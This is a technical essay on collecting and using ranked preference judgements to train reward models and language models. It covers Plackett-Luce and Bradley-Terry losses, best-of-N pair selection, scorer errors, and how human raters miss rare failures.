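The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. Rescaling turns scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and it turns scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 into the same advantages. If a reward model barely distinguishes four bad answers, its tiny, arbitrary differences therefore affect training as strongly as large ones would.

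The size of a penalty also matters when a response has both strengths and faults. If the reward model subtracts only 0.51 points for an invented regulation, an answer that contains one but gains a full point for reading well will score higher than a plain, accurate answer. This can happen even if raters judged every comparison between a top response and a lower one correctly, because their random choices among the lower responses shrank the penalty.

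If raters sort the bottom seven responses by length instead of guessing, 21 of the 36 pairs train the reward model to favour length. The model scores every response by the same rule, so this preference can also affect its scores for the best answers.

### Leaving out the lower places

The simplest remedy is to train only on the rater's first choice and ignore how the rest are ordered. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to teach models to follow instructions with many requirements. It paired each good response with three bad ones, produced by dropping half of the subjective requirements, dropping all of them, or reversing them.

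Training with three losing responses worked better than training with one. After this stage of training, the share of prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B met every requirement rose from 76.3% to 79.4% on one test and from 34.0% to 38.4% on a harder one. A second model improved by similar amounts. Each result comes from a single run, but the gains were consistent across the tests. A model can therefore benefit from more losing responses even when training does not use their order. Hong and colleagues did not test a version that used the order, so it might still help. They also built the bad responses themselves, so no rater had to find the best one.

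Kim and Baek (2025), in *Syntriever*, keep the first two places. Their formula adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every possible order of the remaining items. These later choices add up to one and drop out, which leaves

P(A first, B second) = w(A)/(all worths) × w(B)/(all worths except A's)

They designed this formula for a search system, in which an AI judge picked the more relevant of two passages and the formula placed both above passages retrieved for other searches. It also fits a rater who takes care with only two of nine responses, because it keeps the 15 reliable pairs and ignores the 21 random ones. The penalty for the invented regulation would then keep growing, as it would with a careful rater. But the developer has to know where in the ranking each rater stops taking care, which can differ from rater to rater.

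Training on the top two has also worked well for language models. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), by Tang and Feng, compares several ways of training on choices and rankings. The best version used the top two places with a Mallows model, which makes a ranking less probable the further it departs from a central order. On Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, it beat the strongest method outside their framework by 6.2 percentage points. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, its lead in win rate was 19.5 points before adjusting for length and 4.0 after, so longer answers may explain much of the larger figure. Tang and Feng also found that the choice of formula could affect the results substantially, so the gains do not come only from ignoring the lower places.

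These methods prevent guesses from distorting the scores, but they cannot replace the missing judgements. They don't help a model learn which of two bad answers is worse unless one of those answers sometimes reaches a place that the formula uses.

### Allowing for doubtful rankings

Wu and colleagues keep the whole ranking but assume that it may be wrong. Their method mixes the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss with the loss from the worst possible ranking:

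robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss(recorded ranking) + ρ × loss(worst ranking)

The developer chooses ρ, which sets how much to doubt the record. The worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's current order, so a computer can find it by sorting the scores instead of trying every order.

The method discourages large score gaps. With two responses and ρ at 0.05, the gap stops growing at about 2.9 points even if every rater prefers the same response, because the model never gives that response more than a 95% chance of being preferred. However, the method assumes the same uncertainty across the whole list, rather than more in the lower places.

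With ρ at 0.05, Qwen3-8B scored 0.146 instead of 0.103 when every training ranking had a top-rank error. When every ranking had a near-tie error, the score rose only from 0.322 to 0.327, and with undamaged rankings it fell from 0.362 to 0.347. Raising ρ to 0.10 gave worse results than 0.05 in all five conditions. The method therefore helps most with serious mistakes at the top and does little about small ones between similar responses.

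Wu and colleagues also tested longer lists during training. The model produced two or four responses to each prompt, and a fixed reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the original dataset. These are the shares that GPT-4 judged better:

| Model | Responses ranked | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (ρ = 0.02) | 2 | 7.8% | 10.2% |
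| Qwen3-0.6B (ρ = 0.02) | 4 | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (ρ = 0.05) | 2 | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (ρ = 0.05) | 4 | 23.8% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, both models did slightly worse with four responses than with two, but with it they did 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points better. Most of the improvement came from the correction and very little from the longer list, even though a ranking of four contains six times as many pairs. These rankings came from a reward model, which does not get tired, so a longer list may not be worth much more than a pair even when the judge scores every response.

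## Training on the best and the worst of many responses

Many developers leave out the middle of the ranking. They sample N responses to a prompt, score them all, and train on a single pair made of the best response and one rejected response. The scorer is usually automatic, and N equals the list length K only if a rater sees all the responses together. This method avoids the middle ranks, which are the hardest to order, but the rejected response is often the lowest-ranked one, so the training data depend heavily on the judgement of which response is worst.

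### One pair from N responses

In a best-against-worst pair, the rejected response is the one with the lowest score. In a best-against-random pair, the developer draws the rejected response at random from the N − 1 responses that did not win. With N = 2, both are ordinary pairwise comparisons.

A developer who trains on only the best and worst of N responses discards the other N − 2, although a person or a model had to judge them. Finding the best and worst of nine responses determines the order of 15 of the 36 pairs, and the developer trains on one. The discarded responses still affect the data, because the chosen response had to rank above them.

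Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, used best-against-worst pairs to train reward models. A reward model trained on human judgements picked the best and worst of 64 responses to each prompt. A second model was then trained on those pairs and the human judgements together. Accuracy rose by up to 2.3%, at least as much as when a similar number of human judgements was added instead. A scorer is least likely to misorder a pair when it consists of the best and worst responses. If the first model's estimates of the probability that one response beats another are never off by more than 0.05, then with enough samples at least 90% of the pairs are in the right order.

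Recent projects use much smaller samples. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of four responses. When several tied for the lowest score, the developers picked one or two at random. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to avoid teaching a preference for length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar method, but the chosen response had to have the longer final answer.

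### What a reward model learns from these pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what the Bradley-Terry model recovers from such data, assuming that the scorer always identifies the true best and worst. They started with a simpler version of best-against-random, in which the rejected response is a fresh sample and so occasionally better than the chosen one. With unlimited data, the reward model then learns

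score = ln(chance of being the best of N / chance of being sampled once) + a constant for the prompt

This puts all the responses in the right order, because better responses win more often than their frequency alone would predict. The gaps between scores also widen as N grows. If F(B) is the share of the model's responses that are no better than B, the gap between B and C is roughly

N × ln(F(B)/F(C))

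In real best-against-random and best-against-worst pairs, the chosen response is always the better one, so the gap would grow indefinitely unless something in training limited it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that both methods approach their simpler versions as N grows, provided the scores are bounded.

A wider gap is easier to learn because a small error in the scores will not reverse it. But a larger N makes some comparisons very rare. Suppose the model produces each of the four refund answers a quarter of the time. A is correct and clear, B rambles, C invents a regulation, and D is about hotels. The table leaves out pairs in which both answers are the same kind.

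| N | Gap between B and C (simpler version) | Pairs comparing B and C, best against random | Pairs comparing B and C, best against worst | Pairs comparing A and D, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 12% | 6% | 44% |
| 8 | 3.2 | 4% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 16 | 6.5 | 0.4% | 0.002% | 98% |

With N = 16, a best-against-worst pair compares a response that invents a regulation with one that rambles only if all 16 responses do one or the other. Nearly every pair instead teaches the reward model that a correct answer about refunds is better than an answer about hotels, so it gets almost no direct evidence on whether inventing a regulation is worse than rambling.

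Pukdee and colleagues call the missing property connectivity, or how well the training pairs cover the comparisons the reward model must make later. As N grows, best-against-random pairs come to link the best response to each of the others, while best-against-worst pairs link only the two extremes. The gaps grow in proportion to N, but connectivity can shrink exponentially.

### Choosing N

Because of this trade-off, they advise developers to use a large N when labels are scarce, so that each pair is as informative as possible. When labels are cheap, they consider a small N better, and the developer can use the saved computing to produce more pairs.

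In a simulation with 16 items, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8. With real prompts, responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an automatic scorer, a small N came to match a large N as the number of pairs grew, but did not beat it. Best-against-worst pairs did better than best-against-random pairs when there were few pairs, and about the same when there were many.

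In the real-prompt experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The N = 16 setup needs a quarter as many labels but twice as many responses (32,768 against 16,384). Pukdee and colleagues count choosing the best of 16 as one label, which understates the work a large N requires of human raters. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, because 15 responses have to lose. The maximum of log₂N comparisons that Pukdee and colleagues give for a simple tournament is actually the number of rounds, which is four here. The N = 16 setup would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for N = 2.

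A rater who picks from a list avoids the tournament but, with N = 16, still has to read twice as many responses as with pairs. Reading a quarter as many prompts makes up for this only if a prompt takes more than about 2.7 times as long to read as a response. That could be true when the responses are summaries of long articles, but it is seldom true of chatbot answers. This result therefore favours pairs for most human rating.

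Developers can also change which responses they sample. The gap between two responses widens when more of the model's output falls between them in quality, so including many mediocre responses should help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. In a safety test with N = 4 and 512 pairs, sampling more low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, while sampling more high-scoring ones substantially lowered accuracy.

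### Where to take the rejected response

Pukdee and colleagues studied only the reward model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train language models directly on such pairs, starting from two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They took prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and scored the responses with an existing reward model. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, and they adjusted the win rates for length.

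Sampling more responses did not keep improving performance under the usual recipe, which pairs the best response with the worst. The instruction-tuned Llama model's win rate was 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Performance also fluctuated or eventually fell in the other three models.

Xiao and colleagues then sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven reward levels: the lowest score, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They paired each level with every lower one to make 21 datasets, and trained all four models on each, for a total of 84 trained models. In most cases, the best pair had a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below.

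They repeated part of the experiment on the Llama model with 400 responses per prompt. When the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one, the results were:

| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| Two above | 28.4% |

Moving the rejected response up from the minimum to two standard deviations below the mean gained seven points. Moving it further, to the mean, changed the result by less than a point, which is too little to rely on with 805 questions. For this model, avoiding both the extreme bottom and the top half seems to have mattered more than choosing the position two standard deviations below the mean, which Xiao and colleagues call crucial.

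Their practical method supports this reading. They use the best of all N responses as the preferred example and the lowest of five chosen at random as the rejected one, which they describe as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below. The method still worked, reaching 49.1% with 400 samples and scoring 37.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 34.5 for the usual recipe.

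Other research suggests that the quality of the rejected response matters less than that of the chosen one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) sorted five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst. When the best response was always chosen, changing the rejected one moved the AlpacaEval 2 score only between 33.6 and 36.5. Improving the chosen response while always rejecting the worst raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. Rejecting the worst response gave the highest score here, but the two studies do not conflict, because the worst of five responses is much less extreme than the worst of 400.

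Rejecting a good response by mistake can still do harm, because training steers the model away from it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that a model can reduce its training loss mainly by making the rejected response less likely, and that the chosen response can become less likely too.

### When the lowest score is a mistake

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The best and worst of hundreds of responses differ so much that the model soon learns to separate them, and then learns little more from the pair. Training on these pairs gave the lowest loss of the six datasets they compared, but not the best model.

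Scoring errors offer another explanation. A response can get the lowest score because it is bad or because the scorer underrated it, and a larger set of responses will tend to contain more of both. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), when N responses are all equally good, the highest score is too high by the typical scoring error times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. By symmetry, the lowest score is too low by the same amount, which is 1.2 typical errors with five responses and 3.0 with 400. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same distortion in leaderboards, where scores near the bottom tend to be too low.

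If all errors follow the same bell curve, the lowest-scoring response is still the one most likely to be worst. Occasional large errors are more damaging. Suppose a scorer gives one sound response in 100 a lower score than any bad response, perhaps because of its formatting. At least one such mistake will occur in 5% of samples of five, 45% of samples of 60 and 98% of samples of 400. With 400 responses, the developer would nearly always use a sound response as the rejected one. Taking the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean score would usually avoid this. The guarantee in *West-of-N* does not cover this case, because it assumes that the scorer is never far wrong about any pair.

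Similar mistakes can happen at the top. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that, as the number of responses grows, a wrong answer can eventually get the highest score if wrong answers' scores vary more than correct ones', even when correct answers score higher on average. If correct answers average one point higher and the standard deviations are 1.3 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones, their formula puts the crossover at roughly 260 responses. By the same argument, a correct answer will eventually get the lowest score if correct answers' scores vary more.

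The win rates cannot show whether overfitting or scoring errors caused the decline. A researcher could test this by asking people to compare the lowest-scoring response to each prompt with one scoring two standard deviations below the mean, without showing them the scores. If the lowest-scoring response was usually worse, overfitting would be the more likely cause. If people often preferred it, the cause would be scoring errors.

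### Scorers and raters

An automatic scorer that takes one response at a time evaluates the 400th as fully as the first, so the decline with large N is not evidence of neglect. A longer list only gives the scorer's existing errors more chances to put the wrong response at the top or bottom.

A rater who sees the whole list can also neglect part of it. Take again the rater who guesses every place below second in a list of nine, where one answer invents a regulation and the rest are equally good. This rater will put the bad answer last in one list out of seven, while an attentive rater would do so every time. Picking at random from the eight losers would reject it one time in eight. So if the rater neglects the bottom of the list, asking for the worst response is barely better than picking a loser at random.

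This is less harmful than it would be in a full ranking, because the developer discards the rater's guesses about the middle. The rater never prefers the response with the invented regulation in a pair, so the reward model can still learn to penalise it, but from a seventh as many examples. The other six in every seven pairs compare two equally good answers and are useless for training.

A consistent mistake at the bottom of a ranking is worse than a random one. If a sound response is wrongly put last in a full ranking of nine, the 28 pairs among the other eight are unaffected, but in best-against-worst training it is the only response the model learns to avoid. AI judges that rank a whole list at once carry this risk too. Qwen 72B's humour rankings usually put the first response in the list last, so best-against-worst training on them would mostly have rejected that response, regardless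 of how funny it was.

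## Rare failures in a ranked list

The fourth step of the argument against long lists is that rare failures are among the responses raters examine least. Whether this is true depends on how a failure looks at a glance, because a rater who can't read everything closely has to use first impressions to choose which responses to examine.

### Where a failure ends up

A rater ranking nine refund answers can tell at a glance that an obvious failure, such as the one about hotel bookings, belongs last, and closer reading would not change its place. A glance is inadequate only if the list contains two obvious failures and one is much more serious, because the rater may not see which is worse.

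Raters put a well-written response with a hidden failure, such as the answer with the invented regulation, near the top of the list, and they miss the failure even though they pay attention to the responses there. Showing the response in a pair would not help, because the rater would still have to look up the regulation. Ranking it highly is also the most damaging mistake, because a developer who trains on the best and worst responses in each list will use it as the example to imitate.

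A plain, competent-looking answer might give the wrong deadline for claiming a refund. If the rater has already found two stronger candidates, they might rank this one fifth without ever reading the sentence with the deadline. They might have read it if they had fewer responses to rank. The main concern with long lists is hidden failures like this, in answers that look average.

Nobody knows what share of hidden failures look average. If a model's faulty answers are as fluent as its sound ones, a failure is equally likely to land in any of the nine places. A rater who reads only the top two closely would then read 22% of hidden failures closely, compared with 50% in lists of four. The rater would read the same share of sound responses closely, so failures would get no less attention than sound responses. This is a weaker claim than the fourth step, but the rater would still miss many failures.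 Failures could also cluster at the top, since an invented detail can make an answer look more helpful.

### How often people miss rare targets

Rarity could cause people to miss failures even when they are trying to find them. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among similar objects and say whether it is there. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) established the effect by cutting the share of screens with a target from 50% to 1%, which raised misses from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

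In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), Peltier and Becker had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 shapes, most of them lopsided Ls. The students found 58% of the targets when half the screens contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. They also gave up sooner when targets were rare, taking 4.9 seconds instead of 6.5 to answer correctly on screens without a target. People varied greatly in an earlier experiment that Peltier and Becker cite, in which 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them.

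A model's serious failures may be much rarer than one in ten. The closest evidence comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014), which analysed millions of searches in a phone game about screening airport baggage. Detection fell steeply as items became rarer, following the logarithm of their frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. Players also get little practice at recognising items they hardly ever see, which may explain part of the gap. Raters would get similarly little practice at recognising unusual failures.

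### Missing a target and declining to report it

Someone who reports fewer targets may have failed to notice them, or may have noticed something odd and decided it wasn't a target. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells screens with a target from screens without one. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target.

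In Peltier and Becker's experiment, false alarms fell from 2% of target-free screens to 0.4% when targets became rare. These averages give a d′ of about 2.3 with common targets and 2.4 with rare ones, while c rises from 0.9 to 1.5. By these measures, people could tell the screens apart about as well as before but had become more reluctant to report a target.

However, someone who stops searching early can look reluctant to report targets. Suppose the students had searched only 70% of each screen when targets were common, and their hits and false alarms had both fallen by 30%. Then c would have risen to 1.2 although nobody had become more cautious, and d′ would have fallen to 2.0. A change in c can therefore be partly due to targets that people never looked at.

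*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between a condition where targets appeared on 1% to 30% of trials and one where they appeared on 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), so the true difference could easily be zero. Smaller studies reported larger increases in reluctance, which suggests that the published average is somewhat too high. The analysis also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

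A shift in criterion may matter less for rankings, because raters never have to declare that a response is a failure. A rater who only half suspects that a deadline is wrong can still move the response down two places. If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report what they have noticed, the danger for rankings is smaller than the rise in misses from 7% to 30% suggests.

In a visual search experiment that supports this, Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned for that question. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes both results. However, the people in these experiments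 knew what they were looking for, while a rater comparing nine answers for overall quality may not be looking for errors.

### Boredom

Reluctance cannot explain misses by people who have stopped concentrating. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 screens of 16 letters for a T. Targets appeared on 10% of the screens for some people and on half for the rest. A quarter of the screens were followed by a question about whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else. People were never told whether their answers were right, so they could not report mind wandering to excuse a known mistake.

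People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the increase was larger when targets were rare. On screens with a target, the rare-target group also reported more mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering explains much of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones, although rarity probably also has a direct effect.

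The evidence for "primarily" is weaker than the title suggests. For screens with a target, the statistical model that best fitted accuracy let mind wandering affect accuracy but gave rarity no effect on mind wandering or accuracy, so it cannot explain why people miss rare targets more often. The model in which rarity acts entirely through mind wandering did about ten times worse on one measure of fit, though the two models were too close to separate on another. On screens without a target, rarity had no clear effect on mind wandering. Since no one can assign people to daydream, something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the mind wandering and the misses.

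If boredom causes misses, it is a problem for any format. A rater who has read 300 sound answers in a row may stop paying attention whether the answers came in pairs or in sets of nine. Dewis and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the effect, because asking people about their thoughts so often may have brought their attention back to the task.

### Adding known targets

If people miss targets because they expect few, adding more should help. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments by mixing "probe" screens, which always contained a target, into searches where targets were rare. After most probes, the computer circled the target in red. The researchers measured how many of the ordinary targets people found.

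In the first experiment, 102 students found more of the ordinary targets when there were probes, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Spreading the probes through the task worked about as well as putting the extra screens in one block.

The second experiment is the most relevant to rare failures. Its 160 participants looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os, and the same held with the letters reversed. People improved somewhat even at finding a target that appeared in only a fifth of the probes. So practice on one kind of target did not make people generally more vigilant. By analogy, planting invented regulations in the lists might help raters catch more invented regulations but no more wrong deadlines.

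Eye tracking in the third experiment, with 32 people and 24 letters per screen, showed how people missed targets. Without probes, they found 68.0% of the targets. They never looked at another 17.8%, which leaves about 14% that they looked at and failed to recognise. Probes raised the share they found to 75.6%, mostly by reducing the share they never looked at to 12.5%. On screens without a target, people looked at about the same number of letters, 16.5 without probes and 16.8 with them. They looked first at letters resembling the target that most of the probes contained.

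In the fourth experiment, probes helped with the commonly probed target even without feedback. Becker and colleagues concluded that probes work mainly by making a particular target seem more common.

Changing how people feel about their performance can also reduce misses, but it can increase false alarms. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some people that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. These people missed fewer cancers than those who got no feedback, but they also reported cancer more often where there was none, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change significantly. In a later experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses.

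### From shapes to pages of text

Studies have found the low-prevalence effect with letters, baggage, road hazards and medical images. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the size of the criterion shift between most kinds of image, or between novices and professionals such as radiologists. This consistency makes a similar effect with text more plausible, but none of the studies asked people to find errors in prose.

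Rating text differs from visual search in ways that could make rare failures even easier to miss. A searcher can recognise a target letter such as a T on sight, whereas a rater may have to check a regulation against an outside source. The searcher also knows the target in advance, while a model can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Moving on early saves a rater far more time than it saves a searcher.

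Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made people's shift towards caution about one standard deviation larger. Raters usually get little feedback, so experiments that provide it may overstate the effect for them. However, Dewis and colleagues and Becker and colleagues both found the effect without giving feedback on ordinary trials.

When people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe work by Levari and colleagues in which people widened a category as its members became rarer, counting items they would once have left out. If a model has almost stopped inventing regulations, a rater might start to treat a rambling answer as a serious failure. Rankings would partly hide this change, because the rambling answer could keep the same place whether the rater considered it dangerous or just dull.

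The nearest evidence about training data comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026), which reports a field experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform. Workers looked for blasts, a type of immature blood cell. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout, but Epping and Caplin varied how common they were among the images that came with feedback. Workers missed fewer blasts when the feedback images had a balanced mix, and also when they answered with probabilities. Together with a statistical correction of the answers, these changes made a neural network trained on the labels more reliable. So rarity can distort labels enough to affect the trained model, at least when workers judge single images.

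### A failure in one of 1,000 responses

The low-prevalence effect applies to short lists as well as long ones, so it is not by itself an argument against long lists. Suppose a model fails seriously in 1 of every 1,000 responses, and a developer can have raters judge 3,600 responses, either as 1,800 pairs or as 400 lists of nine. Either way, the responses will include 3.6 failures on average, with about a 3% chance of including none.

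Failures are equally rare per response in both formats, but about 0.2% of the pairs contain one, compared with 0.9% of the lists. If raters adjust to how often a task contains a failure, as searchers seem to adjust to how often a screen contains a target, longer lists might help a little. It is also unclear whether showing fewer items would help. In experiments that Peltier and Becker describe, people missed just as many rare targets when researchers showed half the items on a screen first and added the rest a second later.

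Any advantage for pairs must therefore come from closer reading. For illustration, suppose that raters catch 60% of failures in pairs and 30% in lists of nine. Both rates are invented, since no one has measured them. Suppose also that a caught failure loses every comparison, and that a missed one looks good enough to rank third of nine. In a list, the missed failure beats the six responses below it, so one oversight creates six comparisons in its favour. In a pair, it would beat a random opponent from the other eight 75% of the time.

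| Average result | 1,800 pairs | 400 lists of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Failures present | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Failures caught (invented rates) | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 88% | 66% |
| Comparisons that failures win | 1.1 | 15.1 |
| Comparisons that failures lose | 2.5 | 13.7 |

Failures win 30% of their comparisons when raters see pairs and just over half when raters rank lists. If this pattern continued over many batches, the Bradley-Terry model would learn a penalty of about 0.85 points from the pairs and a bonus of about 0.1 points from the lists. Training on the lists would slightly encourage the failure.

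But this result comes entirely from the invented rates. If raters caught 60% of failures in both formats, failures would win 30% of their comparisons in both. The result also depends on where raters rank the failures they miss. A missed failure in fifth place wins four comparisons and loses four, so the reward model learns nothing about the fault from it.

Judging 3,600 responses in pairs also takes longer, because raters have to read 1,800 prompts instead of 400. If a prompt takes as long to read as a response, raters could read about 1,333 pairs in the time needed to read 400 lists in full. Those pairs would contain only 2.7 failures on average. At the 60% rate, raters would catch 1.6 of these, still more than the 1.1 from lists. Lists would reveal more failures in the same time if raters caught more than 44% of the failures in them. But raters who catch few failures in lists are probably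 not reading every response, so the lists may take less time than assumed here.

### What a rank cannot record

Even when a rater catches a serious failure and ranks it last, the ranking does not show that it was serious, because every list without ties has a last place. Of the 400 last-placed responses in the example, one from each list, on average only 1.1 are there because a rater caught the failure. The rest are the weakest of the nine in their list, and some may be good. Training does not distinguish the dangerous responses in last place from the dull ones.

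Pairwise comparisons also don't record how much worse one answer is than another. A dangerous answer that loses to a sound one is recorded the same way as a dull answer that loses to a slightly livelier one. Collecting more comparisons can show that raters reject one fault more consistently than another, but not how severe each fault is. If raters preferred correctly spelled answers to misspelled ones 95% of the time, and safe answers to dangerous ones 95% of the time, the reward model would learn the same gap in reward for both.

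Rankings don't record how much worse one response is than another. This matters most for rare failures because reinforcement learning raises the average score. Suppose the reward model scores a dangerous answer three points below an ordinary one. A model that produces such an answer once in 1,000 responses loses only 0.003 points on average, so removing the failure is worth no more than making every response 0.003 points more pleasant. If the developer considers the failure 100 times worse than those three points imply, removing it should be worth 0.3 points, but the rankings don't show this. Asking raters a separate question about failures could provide that information.

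### When correct answers are the rare ones

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* provides some evidence about rarity in ranked lists, although it concerns AI judges and rare successes. A language model answered each of thousands of difficult questions at least 16 times, giving its reasoning each time. An AI judge then ranked the reasoning from eight answers at a time, without seeing which options the model had chosen. The researchers measured how often the judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one from the same list, which random ranking would do half the time.

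In the main analysis of 15,336 questions, the judge did worse than chance on the questions with the fewest correct answers, tending to rank the rare correct answers below the wrong ones. Its rankings improved quickly as correct answers became more common, and the fitted curve reached half of its rise above chance by the time about 15% of the answers were correct.

The judge's mistakes on hard questions seem to come from the questions themselves, rather than from a lone correct answer looking odd in a list of wrong ones. To test this, the researchers gave the judge lists with exactly two correct and six wrong answers for 12,184 questions. The judge still did worse on questions that the model had seldom answered correctly, although correct answers were equally common in every list. When a question is so hard that a model nearly always gets it wrong, the reasoning behind its wrong answers may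 be as persuasive as the reasoning behind its correct ones.

Questions that the model usually answers correctly are closer to the case of rare failures. On these questions, the judge generally ranked correct answers above wrong ones. But when more than 62.5% of the answers to a question were correct, choosing the judge's top-ranked answer was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than choosing the most common answer. In some lists, the judge put a wrong answer first even though most of the others were right. Closer attention to the lower places would not have caught these failures. They were much more common than one in 1,000, since the model answered each question at most 128 times.

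## Ways of collecting judgements that cover every response

A developer can make it harder for raters to skip responses by showing fewer at a time or by asking a separate question about each one. Both take more work than a single ranking, and a rater can still answer carelessly.

### Pairs

In a pairwise comparison, the rater has to choose between two responses and cannot leave either one at the bottom of a long list. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much this helps an AI judge. GPT-5 first scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, one at a time, and the highest score won. Landesberg then used reference scores stored with the data to calculate how much of the possible gain the judge had captured:

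recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

Suppose four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking at random would average 0.74, so a perfect judge would gain 0.16. GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain, which here would mean an average of only 0.78.

One reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg therefore had it compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. When the single scores had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparison picked the better response about 79% of the time. These figures make direct comparison look somewhat better than it is, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

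The 61% figure is for choosing the better of two responses and may not carry over to longer lists. In a smaller test, GPT-5 compared all six pairs among four responses to each of 40 prompts. Its recovery was 69%, compared with 80% from single scores, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse with pairs on 100 prompts, at 12% compared with 26% from single scores. Pairs did better in a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, at 51% compared with 21%, but hardly any of those prompts had all six comparisons. GPT-5's recovery from single scores was 21% in one test and 80% in another, so the set-up matters a great deal.

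Comparing responses in pairs covers the worst responses as well as the best. If a rater compares all 28 pairs among eight responses, each response appears in seven comparisons. But the rater has to read 56 responses, counting repeats, and the experiment by de Langis and colleagues showed that people skip parts of the text even when they see only two responses.

### Tournaments

A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, used knockouts to train a model that writes long research answers. One version works like this:

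1. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a program shuffles them into four pairs.
2. An AI judge picks the better response in each pair, using a list of criteria written for that prompt. The winner gets a point and goes through to the next round.
3. The four winners meet in two semi-finals, and the last two responses meet in a final. The whole tournament takes seven judgements.
4. The program shuffles all eight responses again and runs two more tournaments.
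5. It adds up each response's points and rescales the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. Training uses these numbers as rewards.

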